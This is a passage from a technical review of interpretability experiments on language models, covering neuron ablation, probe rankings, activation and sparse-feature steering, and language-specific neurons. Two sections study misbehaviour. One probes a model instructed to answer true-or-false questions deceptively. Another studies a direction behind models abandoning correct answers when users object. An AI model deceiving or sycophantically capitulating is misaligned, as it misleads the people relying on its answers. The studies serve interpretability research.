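Ablation results for language models also conflict. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite a study in which ablating the well-known "sentiment neuron", a unit that tracks whether a product review is positive or negative, had little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. They cite another in which ablating neurons associated with linguistic properties did more damage than ablating other neurons. They recommend testing for damage on the examples that contain the feature, checking whether this damage grows with selectivity, and comparing it with the damage from removing a direction that combines several units.

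How researchers select neurons can matter more than how many they remove. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compares three groups of 28 neurons in a language model, each about 0.006% of the total. Zeroing the neurons whose impact scores differed most between a target task and random text lowered performance by 17.8%. Zeroing the neurons with the highest average impact scores, or randomly chosen neurons, had almost no effect. Selecting neurons for their response to a particular task found important ones here, although the scores measured each neuron's impact rather than its activation alone.

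Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared methods for ranking neurons by what they encode. Their "neurons" are the 768 numbers in the vector that each layer of multilingual BERT produces for a word, rather than neurons inside an MLP. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute (such as tense or gender) and layer, using nine languages and three rankings:

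- LINEAR trains a linear probe and ranks neurons by the average size of their weights.
- GAUSSIAN assumes that activations follow a bell curve and adds whichever neuron most improves its probe, one at a time.
- PROBELESS needs no probe. It averages each neuron's activation for each label, such as past and present tense, and ranks neurons by how much the averages differ.

LINEAR can give a high rank to a neuron that carries only noise, for the reason Haufe and colleagues identified, while PROBELESS would give the same neuron a score of zero.

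Researchers usually judge a ranking of neurons by training a probe on only the top ones. The first pitfall Antverg and Belinkov identify is that the resulting accuracy depends on the probe as well as the ranking. To separate the two, they paired each probe with the other rankings, random rankings and reversed rankings, which start with the supposedly least informative neurons. In about half of the 156 combinations, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other probe did with its own. The better probe was sometimes the Gaussian one and sometimes the linear one.

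The rankings were still informative. For a given ranking, each probe generally performed best with the highest-ranked neurons, worse with random ones, and worst with the lowest-ranked. But the Gaussian probe had a smaller control gap, which suggests that some of its accuracy came from memorizing words. With small sets of neurons, the linear probe performed better with the GAUSSIAN ranking than with its own.

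### Do the best-ranked neurons matter to the model?

The second pitfall Antverg and Belinkov describe is assuming that the neurons that best encode an attribute are also the ones the model uses. They first tried ablation, and in most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the model's output. No ranking was clearly better than the others, and in some cases ablating from the bottom of a ranking worked better than from the top. BERT's input included every word it had to predict, as in the main amnesic probing experiment, so the task may have been too easy to reveal much damage.

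They then tried to change the attribute instead of removing it. To turn a word with label $z$ into one with label $z'$, they shifted each selected neuron by

$$h_i\leftarrow h_i+\alpha_i\big(q_i(z')-q_i(z)\big),$$

where $q_i(z)$ is the neuron's average activation for the label $z$. The factor $\alpha_i$ was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and smaller for neurons further down. They counted an output as successful if the model produced the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" for "makes".

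Shifting 50 neurons from the PROBELESS ranking in layer 2 changed the gender of Spanish words 37% of the time. Zeroing the same neurons never did so, and changed only 1% of the outputs. The table gives success rates in layer 2 at the point where shifting more neurons helped little, with the number of neurons in brackets.

| Attribute | LINEAR | GAUSSIAN | PROBELESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
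| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

PROBELESS usually did worse than the other two rankings in the probing tests, but in multilingual BERT it generally changed more words than they did while shifting fewer neurons. GAUSSIAN, which was best at finding small sets of neurons for a probe, changed words least effectively. In another multilingual model, XLM-R, PROBELESS and LINEAR were about equally effective, and GAUSSIAN again did worst. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that PROBELESS tends to find neurons the model uses.

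The comparison favours PROBELESS, however, because the size of each shift depends on the same difference between averages that PROBELESS uses to rank neurons. Suppose this difference is 2 for one neuron and 0.1 for another, and the output has a gradient of 0.1 with respect to each. With a factor of 8, the shifts are 16 and 0.8, and their estimated effects on the output are 1.6 and 0.08. PROBELESS would rank the first neuron higher, and its larger effect would make it seem more important, though the output is equally sensitive to both. LINEAR might also benefit, since its top neurons overlap with those of PROBELESS more than GAUSSIAN's do. Moving every neuron by the same amount would show more clearly which ones the model is sensitive to.

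The intervention experiments covered only English, Spanish and French. The neuron rankings also overlapped between languages. For grammatical number in layer 7, PROBELESS's top 100 neurons for Spanish and its top 100 for French had 70 in common, compared with 13 expected by chance.

### Neurons that recur across models

Another way to find important neurons, which requires no labels, is to look for ones that several models develop independently. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, trained 18 small translation models that read English. Fifteen translated it into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and three copied it. The three models for each target language learned from different sets of 500,000 sentences.

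Neuron 12 in one model has no particular connection to neuron 12 in another, so the researchers matched neurons by how their activations rose and fell over the same text. One of their scores is a neuron's strongest correlation with any neuron in any other model:

$$\operatorname{MaxCorr}(x_i^m)=\max_{j,\;m'\neq m}\big|\rho(x_i^m,x_j^{m'})\big|.$$

Here $x_i^m$ is neuron $i$ in model $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two neurons. A second score, MinCorr, finds the best match in each other model and keeps the weakest of these correlations. If a neuron's best matches in two other models have correlations of 0.9 and 0.3, its MaxCorr is 0.9 and its MinCorr is 0.3. A third method predicts a neuron's activation from all the neurons in another model, so it also detects information spread over many neurons in that model.

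Bau and colleagues zeroed neurons in the top layer of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the English sentence. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which rates overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. In an English–Spanish model, zeroing the top 10% of neurons (50 out of 500) by any of these scores lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 10% lowered it by only 2 or 3. The top neurons also mattered more than the bottom ones in other language pairs.

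Recurrence therefore predicted how important a neuron was without showing what it did. Many of the top neurons tracked simple properties. In the English–Spanish model, a word's position in the sentence explained 92% of the variance of one neuron, and the word's identity explained 94% for another. Some grammatical and structural detectors also ranked highly. In 13 of the 15 translation models, the neuron that best detected text inside parentheses was among the top 37 by MaxCorr. A neuron that tracked verb tense in an English–Arabic model had much weaker counterparts in the models that only copied English, so which neurons recur may depend on the task.

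Modifying some of the neurons that predicted a grammatical property also changed that property. Setting a single neuron to a new value turned past tense into present in 67% of cases. Modifying the five best neurons for each property changed grammatical number in at most 37% of cases and gender in 21%.

The ablation experiment compares the top of each ranking with the bottom and has no random control. The bottom neurons might have been weak or nearly inactive, in which case zeroing them would do little regardless of how good the ranking was. Ablating 50 random neurons as well would have shown how much more damage came from ablating the top neurons than from ablating typical ones.

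*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points and found that 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs. Most of these "universal" neurons had a clear interpretation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou et al., 2025) then ablated such neurons in five small GPT-2 models, where they made up 5–6% of the total. Zeroing them raised the loss much more than zeroing non-universal neurons, especially in the first layer.

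The size of that difference is hard to interpret because it is unclear how many neurons the control zeroed. Nandan and colleagues say that it zeroed all non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the MLP neurons, and that the model's predictions changed very little. That would be remarkable, because it implies that the model barely needs most of its MLP neurons. If they zeroed a smaller group, the comparison depends on its size, which they do not report.

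Recurrence across models is also a different kind of stability from the invariance that Verma and colleagues measure within one model. If every model learned neurons that detect Devanagari letters, those neurons would recur across models but would not activate on Hindi text written in Latin letters.

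## Steering and ablating decoded directions and sparse features

Antverg and Belinkov changed more words by shifting neurons than by zeroing them. Researchers can also shift a layer's activations along a direction found by a probe or a sparse autoencoder, then check whether the output takes on the property that the direction encodes.

### Adding a direction to the activations

The direction that researchers add to a layer's vector $h$ can be a probe's weights $w$. If the probe predicts a number, researchers can choose the strength that makes it predict any value they like. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, use

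$$h'=h+\frac{y^{*}-y}{w^{\top}w}\,w,$$

where $y$ is the current value of the property and $y^{*}$ is the target. With $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $h=(3,\,1)$, the probe's score is 2.6. Raising it to 4.6 means adding $2w$, which gives $(4.2,\,2.6)$.

The formula guarantees only that this probe will give a new reading. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it on a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A probe on the first layer of the model's language component predicted how much of the task remained, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. They then shifted the activations to make the task seem a fifth further along. The readings from probes on all the later layers did not change, and the robot's movements did not come to match those from the later point in the task.

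A probe's weights can also be the wrong direction to add, because they are fitted to detect a feature and may not match how the activations change when the feature is present. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared them with the difference between a model's average activations on positive and negative examples. On a task involving conflicts between the prompt and what the model had learned in training, adding the difference in averages raised the success rate from 38% to 64% in Llama 2 7B and from 41% to 60% in Gemma 2 2B. Adding the probe's weights raised it to 65% in Llama, but only to 42% in Gemma.

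To steer with a sparse feature, researchers raise its activation. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, find the largest activation $a_{\max}$ of any feature on the prompt and add a multiple $s$ of it to feature $i$:

$$a_i\leftarrow a_i+s\,a_{\max}.$$

The decoder then turns the altered features back into a vector for the next layer. This adds $s\,a_{\max}d_i$ to the vector, where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. Decoding also replaces the layer's original vector with the autoencoder's inexact copy, so the model's activations change slightly even when $s=0$. Jørgensen and Hansen avoid this by adding the reconstruction error back after they set a feature to its new value.

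The right steering strength differs between features. Steering too weakly has no visible effect, and steering too strongly makes the model repeat itself. Arad and colleagues tried 12 values of $s$ between 0.2 and 20 and picked the one that gave the most concept-related words relative to the perplexity of the generated text. They excluded strengths that produced more than three such words per 20-token text on average, because text above that limit tended to be incoherent.

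### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues measure separately whether a sparse feature responds to a concept and whether it can make the model write about that concept. They first list the 20 tokens that the feature would promote if it acted directly on the model's output. To do this, they multiply the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token.

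The input score uses up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active. The score is the share of these sentences in which the token that activates the feature most is in the feature's list of 20 tokens.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer with $s=10$. Among the 20 listed tokens, they find the one that now ranks highest in the model's predictions. If it has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they calculate

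$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p.$$

The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. The vocabulary is so large that the first factor is almost 1 for any likely token, so the score is roughly the rise in the probability of the best listed token.

The list for one feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 consists of variants of "primary". The feature's input score is 0.82, so it detects the word well, but its output score is 0.000005. After the prompt "She saw a", weak steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary".

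A feature in layer 22 has a list of variants of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At moderate steering strength, the model wrote about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". At high strength, it repeated "hair".

The "primary" feature cannot make the model write its own concept, but it does affect the later layers, since "school" is a sensible word after "primary". A low output score shows only that the feature does not directly promote the tokens on its list. A feature that makes the model write in Hindi could also score low if it slightly raised the probability of thousands of Hindi words.

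Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer, 2,600 in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Very few features scored high on both.

Steering with even those few features often failed to produce their main concept. One of them has "contact" at the top of its list, an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22, but steering with it made the model write "lenses" several times in one sentence. Steering with another, for "long", produced "term". "Lenses" and "term" appear further down their features' lists and tend to follow the main word. These features seem to combine the behaviour of the "primary" feature with that of the "hair" feature.

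Choosing features by output score made steering more effective. Without selection, the generated texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens. Using only features that scored at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while random subsets of the same size brought no significant improvement. Among late-layer features, selection still raised the average from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4, so the gain does not come only from choosing late layers.

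Some of this improvement follows from the definitions. The output score measures whether steering promotes the listed tokens at the next position, and the test counts the same tokens over the next 20 positions. A fairer test would measure success independently of the list.

### Detecting a concept and writing about it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, had already built such a test. Their benchmark, usually written AxBench, compares methods for detecting a concept in text with methods for steering a model towards it. In the steering part, a language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

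$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen give an example in which a feature for alcohol was active while the model answered how to say "good evening" in French. It correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The ratings were 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 1.5.

Wu and colleagues found that methods based on a model's activations, such as taking the difference between average activations with and without a concept, were best at detecting concepts. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every other method, and finetuning came second. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

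The table gives steering scores for two layers of Gemma 2 9B. LoRA finetunes a model by training a small number of extra weights, and ReFT-r1, a method by Wu and colleagues, learns one direction for both detection and steering. The last two rows are from Arad and colleagues, and the rest are from Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoRA | 0.60 | 0.58 |
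| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Difference in averages | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Sparse features | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Sparse features, repeated | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Sparse features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

So a direction can be among the best for detecting a concept but poor at making a model write about it. Arad and colleagues attribute part of the poor result for sparse features to how Wu and colleagues chose them, and report that choosing features by output score improves steering two- to threefold.

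That figure compares their best result with the original one. Their replication without selection scored higher than the original, perhaps because they used different instructions or the ratings vary between judges. Compared with this replication, selection raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and by 21% in layer 31. Each feature also stands for one concept in the benchmark, so dropping a feature drops its concept. The score with selection therefore covers fewer concepts than the other methods' scores, and possibly easier ones.

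Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) chose features mainly by what they encode. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and treated every sparse feature as a probe that predicted a tag if the feature was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They scored these predictions with a version of F1 that corrects for how common a tag is. They kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag among those with at least 50 posts for the tag and an output score above 0.001.

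In several forums, the chosen features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as the LoRA reference in AxBench and much better than difference in means, though prompting still worked better. When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score and chose features by the features' predictions alone, performance fell only modestly, which surprised them. Steering with features that encoded a topic well therefore often made the model produce that topic.

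The two studies measure encoding differently, so this result need not conflict with the finding that input and output scores are rarely both high. An input score is high if a feature is most active on particular words. A feature that predicts the tag "baseball" has to be active through much of a post about baseball, including just before the model would write a word such as "pitcher". Its activity may therefore reflect words that are about to appear as well as words that have just appeared.

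The comparison with LoRA also favors sparse features. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the strength for each feature separately, but they report that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features. The LoRA score comes from the benchmark's original concepts, not the Stack Exchange tags. The tags may be easier, since prompting also scored higher with them. The selection depended partly on steering and not on encoding alone, because Jørgensen and Hansen tuned some of its settings to improve steering in layer 32. The method also worked in layer 17, which they did not use for tuning, but it did not work well in Llama 3.1 8B.

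Liu and colleagues also found that activation statistics identify some, but not all, of the sparse features useful for steering. In Llama 2 7B, using the features whose average activations differed most between positive and negative examples raised the success rate for steering sentiment from 38% to 60%. Adding features with similar directions, some of which ranked lower on activation difference, raised it to 63%.

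### Features behind a truth probe

A probe's direction mixes many sparse features, some of which may not affect the output. Tiwari and colleagues (September 2026) tested this with a probe that separates true statements from false ones in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively and recorded how often an ablation reversed its answer.

The layer's 16,384 sparse features were ranked once by the alignment between the probe's weights and each feature's decoder direction, $|w^{\top}d_i|$, and once by the average size of the gradient $\partial M/\partial a_i$, where $M$ is the score for "True" minus the score for "False". The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. The rankings are therefore related, but most of the features that align best with the probe are not among those that the output is most sensitive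 to.

To ablate a set of features $S$, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted what those features add to the layer's vector:

$$h'=h-\sum_{i\in S}a_i d_i.$$

Ablating 16 features that ranked high in both lists reversed 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 reversed 27%. Ablating equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe reversed about 6%, and ablating random sets reversed 1%. Ablating the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

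The gap was smaller when they ranked the features on one half of the data and ablated them on the other. Ablating shared features reversed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and still 1% for random features.

The results do not show that a gradient ranking is better than a probe. In another comparison, all sets had 16 features:

| Features ablated | Answers reversed (%) |
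|---|---|
| Highest contribution to the probe's score, counting activation | 17.6 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 |
| Highest alignment with the probe | 6.1 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4 |
| Random | 0.8 |

Both rankings ignore how active a feature is. A feature that is inactive on these prompts contributes nothing to the probe's score, and ablating it changes nothing, even if it is perfectly aligned with the probe or has a large gradient. When Tiwari and colleagues instead selected features by their contribution to the probe's score, they found the most effective set, without using gradients.

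Removing the probe's entire direction reversed 18.1% of the answers, so this probe had found something that the model uses. However, the geometry of the probe's weights alone does not reliably identify the features responsible. The study covers one layer of one model, so other probes may behave differently.

The reversals were also one-sided. When the researchers ablated 16 shared features on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The ablation lowered accuracy from 40% to 33%.

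### Stronger and weaker probe directions

If encoding is evidence of use, a direction that predicts a behaviour better should also have a larger effect on it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for this pattern in models that give up a correct answer when the user objects. For each model, they took the average activations when it switched to a wrong answer and subtracted the average when it kept its answer, comparing only episodes with the same question.

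They scored each direction by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random episode in which the model switched above a random one in which it did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. They then removed the direction at every layer and measured how much the model's switching rate changed.

| Model | AUROC | Change in switching (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
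| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the best direction had a clear effect, reducing switching from 17.8% to 13.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance. They add that even the weakest direction predicted switching significantly better than chance, so statistical significance would not have been enough to identify a causally relevant direction.

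Three directions are little evidence for a general relationship, especially as each comes from a different model. The effects do not follow the order of the scores, because the estimated effect of the lowest-scoring direction lies between the other two. Its interval includes −4.8, so the experiment cannot show that this direction matters less than the highest-scoring one. The Llama result is firmer because its interval excludes a reduction that large.

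Aamir and Bin Adil use the weak direction in Qwen 1.5B as a negative control for their best direction, which is in Qwen 7B. Removing a random direction from Qwen 7B would have shown more clearly whether the effect depends on which direction is removed. The episodes they compared also always differed in the type of objection, so the directions may partly encode the user's wording.

### Checking a steering experiment

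Steering can produce the intended words while damaging the rest of the answer. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a user asks what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, and a model with a raised "China" feature recommends sights in Beijing. The answer gets the top rating for the concept and zero for following the instruction. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which may be acceptable in research but makes it less useful in a product.

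A coherence check is therefore necessary, and its strictness depends on the task. Tiwari and colleagues count an output as coherent if it is "True" or "False", and 100% of outputs passed for every set of features. This rules out nonsense, but a damaged model could still choose between the two words at random. The one-sided reversals and the small effect of random features are better evidence against general damage. The size of the intervention is also better evidence, because removing the shared features reversed more answers than removing those most aligned with the probe, even though the shared features made up only 5.7% of the vector's length and the probe-aligned ones made up 13.9%.

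Strong steering also creates unnatural activations. With $s=10$, a feature becomes at least ten times as active as the strongest feature on the prompt, which may never happen on ordinary text. Strongly steering the "hair" feature is sufficient to make the model produce the word, but the feature may not be necessary when the model writes about hair normally.

When steering fails, the direction may be irrelevant to the output, but the strength, the layer or the measurement could also be wrong. For example, steering with Jørgensen and Hansen's "Spain" feature made the model write a code comment and its message in Spanish, but the judge scored the output zero for the concept. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by first testing the same intervention in a case where it should work.

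Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, probed Qwen3.5 4B as it wrote out its reasoning on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, one probe predicted that name with 97% accuracy, while another predicted the final answer with only 22% accuracy (chance was 19%). To test whether the model used the decoded information, they steered layer 20 along the direction that most shifted a probe's prediction toward another candidate.

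Han and colleagues had decided in advance that the results would count only if steering at the point where the model writes its final answer could change that answer. Steering there changed none of 400 answers, so they classed the experiment as uninterpretable. Steering did affect the model elsewhere, changing the next token in 20 of 400 cases when applied before wrong candidates. Without the final-answer check, they might have taken the weak effects as evidence that the model does not use what the probes found.

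In an exploratory follow-up, Han and colleagues replaced the entire layer-20 vector just before one candidate's name with the vector from just before another's. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. With random noise of the same size, the model still wrote the original name 99% of the time. Layer 20 therefore contains information that controls the next name, even though steering had barely changed which name the model wrote. The swap does not show which part of the vector matters, and Han and colleagues note that its success is close to expected, because a vector from just before a name must contain whatever the later layers need to produce that name.

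## Ablating language-specific neurons and why studies disagree

Researchers use activation statistics such as LAPE to find neurons that respond mainly to one language. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups removed such neurons to test whether language models depend on them. Some found severe damage confined to one language, and others found almost no damage. The groups selected different neurons, removed different numbers of them, and measured the damage in different ways.

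### Zeroing LAPE neurons

In 2024, Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons that LAPE had assigned to each language in Llama 2 and in BLOOM, an older multilingual model. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose mainly in the language whose neurons they had zeroed.

In the same study, Llama 2 70B answered open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the average rating for Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. With the Chinese neurons zeroed, one answer that should have been in simplified Chinese became a mixture of traditional characters and English.

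The damage also spread to similar languages. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the rating for French from 4.19 to 2.57, almost as much as zeroing the French neurons did (2.50). LAPE allows for such overlap, since it can assign the same neuron to several languages.

Most of the language-specific neurons in Llama 2 70B were near the two ends of the network. Of its 80 layers, the second had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had over 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers translate each language into a shared representation, and the last layers turn the result into words of a particular language. BLOOM fits only the part about the last layers. The first 20 of its 30 layers had fewer than 100 language-specific neurons in total, and the rest were in the last ten.

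Llama 2 sometimes answers in the wrong language. To correct this, Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the LAPE neurons for the user's language to their average on text in that language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 87% to 99% for Chinese, and quality ratings improved in five of the six languages. They did not report the effect of raising random neurons, but LAPE neurons still seem to help determine which language the model writes in.

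### Selecting neurons by relevance

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, score neurons by relevance instead of activity. Their method takes the model's score for an output and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it, working backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron gets a relevance value $R$ for each text. For each language, Le and Li then calculate the kurtosis of these values,

$$\text{kurtosis}(R)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4},$$

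where $\mu$ is their mean and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. They select neurons whose kurtosis is high in the target language compared with the others.

Kurtosis is high when a few extreme values stand out from the rest. A neuron with a relevance of 10 on 1% of texts and 0 on the others has a kurtosis of 98. If its relevance were 10 on half of the texts, its kurtosis would be 1. But a neuron with a relevance of 0.001 on 1% of texts and 0 on the others also has a kurtosis of 98, so high kurtosis does not mean the neuron contributes much. The evidence that the selected neurons matter has to come from the ablation.

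Le and Li zeroed sets of neurons in Llama 2 7B and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in English (MMLU), Chinese (C-Eval) and Vietnamese (Belebele). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the neuron sets. Guessing would score about 25% on each test.

| Neurons zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
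| Random, control for English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Random, control for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

Zeroing LAPE's English neurons did not affect English accuracy, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 3.3 points and zeroing CRANE's English neurons lowered it by 11. This is good evidence that CRANE finds neurons the model needs, but weaker evidence against LAPE. With Tang and colleagues' settings, LAPE finds only 95 English neurons in this model, compared with 583 Chinese ones. Le and Li state that every method had the same neuron budget but do not report its size. Zeroing 95 random neurons out of 352,000 would be unlikely to lower accuracy by 3.3 points, so the random set may have been much larger than a standard LAPE set.

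CRANE's neurons are also not very specific to one language. Zeroing the English set cut the model's advantage over guessing by about half in English, but by about two thirds in Chinese and three quarters in Vietnamese. Zeroing the Vietnamese set damaged English almost as much as zeroing the English set did.

Le and Li measure specificity with a score they call LangSpec-F1. It is the harmonic mean of

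$$\text{precision}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{target}}+\Delta_{\text{other}}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{S_{\text{target}}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the accuracy lost in the target language, $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the largest loss in any other language, and $S_{\text{target}}$ is the original accuracy. A precision of 0.5 means that the two losses are equal. CRANE's English set scored 0.33 overall and its random control scored 0.13, but their precision was almost the same, at 0.55 and 0.53. CRANE's advantage for English therefore came from causing more damage, rather than from confining it to English.

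CRANE's Chinese set scored 0.08, below its random control's 0.15, because zeroing the Chinese set lowered performance by 1.6 points in Chinese and 3.8 in Vietnamese. When Le and Li zeroed the English set in the chat version of the model, the average rating of its Vietnamese answers fell from 7.0 to 3.2. Zeroing the Vietnamese set lowered that rating only to 4.9.

### Comparing full activation distributions

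*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) selects a neuron if the distribution of its activations in one or a few languages barely overlaps with the distribution in the other languages. To ablate a neuron, the researchers set its activation to its average in the other languages rather than to zero. They measure damage as the rise in loss in nats (natural-log units). A rise of 1 nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.

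In Llama 3.1 8B, the method selected 2,972 neurons that each belong to a single language, compared with LAPE's 4,587. Averaged over seven languages, removing them did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as removing LAPE's neurons, and very little damage to the other languages. To check whether extreme replacement values caused the damage, the researchers moved random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by 0.013 nats, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons.

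Part of the advantage depends on the replacement value. The paper also reports results for setting both methods' neurons to zero, and the same per-neuron calculation on those results gives a ratio of about 2.4.

The choice between zero and the average as a replacement value matters most for English. LAPE found 61 English neurons, and removing them raised the loss on English by 0.004 nats with either replacement. The new method found 188. Replacing their activations with the averages raised the loss by 1.466 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 4.3, but zeroing them raised it by only 0.011 nats. About 70% of these neurons have negative average activations on English, and most of the averages are close to zero. Zeroing such a neuron on English text therefore hardly changes its activation, while substituting its average for other languages clearly does. Le and Li's comparison used only zeroing,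 so it could not have revealed the role of neurons like these.

LAPE's 61 English neurons may still influence which language the model writes in. When the researchers used LAPE neurons to push the model from another language into English, 97% of its output was in English. This does not show that the 61 neurons are sufficient, because the researchers also changed the neurons for the original language, and these models tend to fall back on English anyway. Pushing the model from English into another language with LAPE neurons worked only 1% of the time. Using English neurons with negative averages raised this to 75%.

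LAPE did better on Chinese, where removing its neurons raised the loss by 0.332 nats, compared with 0.009 for the new method. The new method had assigned only 27 neurons to Chinese alone because it classified most Chinese neurons as shared, mainly with Japanese. Removing the 232 neurons that the two languages share raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Testing only the neurons specific to Chinese would therefore have missed most of the neurons that Chinese text depends on.

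### Academic subjects and languages

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, compared languages with a kind of property for which models seem to have no dedicated neurons. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 939,008 neurons in total: Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. For each neuron, they calculated

$$\sigma_d=\frac{M_d}{\sum_{d'}M_{d'}},$$

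where $M_d$ is the neuron's average absolute activation on domain $d$. With four domains, a neuron that is equally active on all of them has a share of 0.25 for each. Armstrong and colleagues call a neuron strongly selective if one share exceeds 0.60.

The first four domains were academic subjects: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. A linear probe could identify the subject of a question with over 85% accuracy, but no neuron passed the 0.60 threshold. The probe must therefore use smaller differences spread over many neurons.

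The second four were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, where 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons passed the threshold. Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the 2% of neurons with the largest share for each domain and subtracted the damage caused by zeroing the same number of random neurons. The loss on the target domain rose by an average of 1.82 nats in Qwen, 2.19 in Llama and 3.37 in Mistral, while the average change on the other domains was between −0.06 and 0.01. An increase of 1.82 nats multiplies perplexity by about 6, and an increase of 3.37 by about 29.

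They attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, so training on one can adjust some neurons without disturbing those used for the other. Questions about biology and physics, by contrast, share most of their vocabulary and grammar. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training data.

Although no neurons were strongly selective for a subject, weakly selective neurons may still have somewhat specific effects. Removing the top 2% of neurons for a subject lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 0.121 to 0.181 more than removing random neurons did, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on the other subjects fell by 0.031 to 0.076. Armstrong and colleagues describe this damage as flat, but it was up to 2.4 times as large on the target subject as on the others.

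The Spanish and Chinese neurons were mostly in the last layers, with no second group near the input like the one Tang and colleagues had found in Llama 2. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moves the processing of foreign-language input into shared neurons. But the language neurons in BLOOM, which was not instruction-tuned, were also mostly near the output.

The neurons that responded to code mattered for mathematics. Armstrong and colleagues gave each model 150 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in English. The table shows the percentage each model answered correctly.

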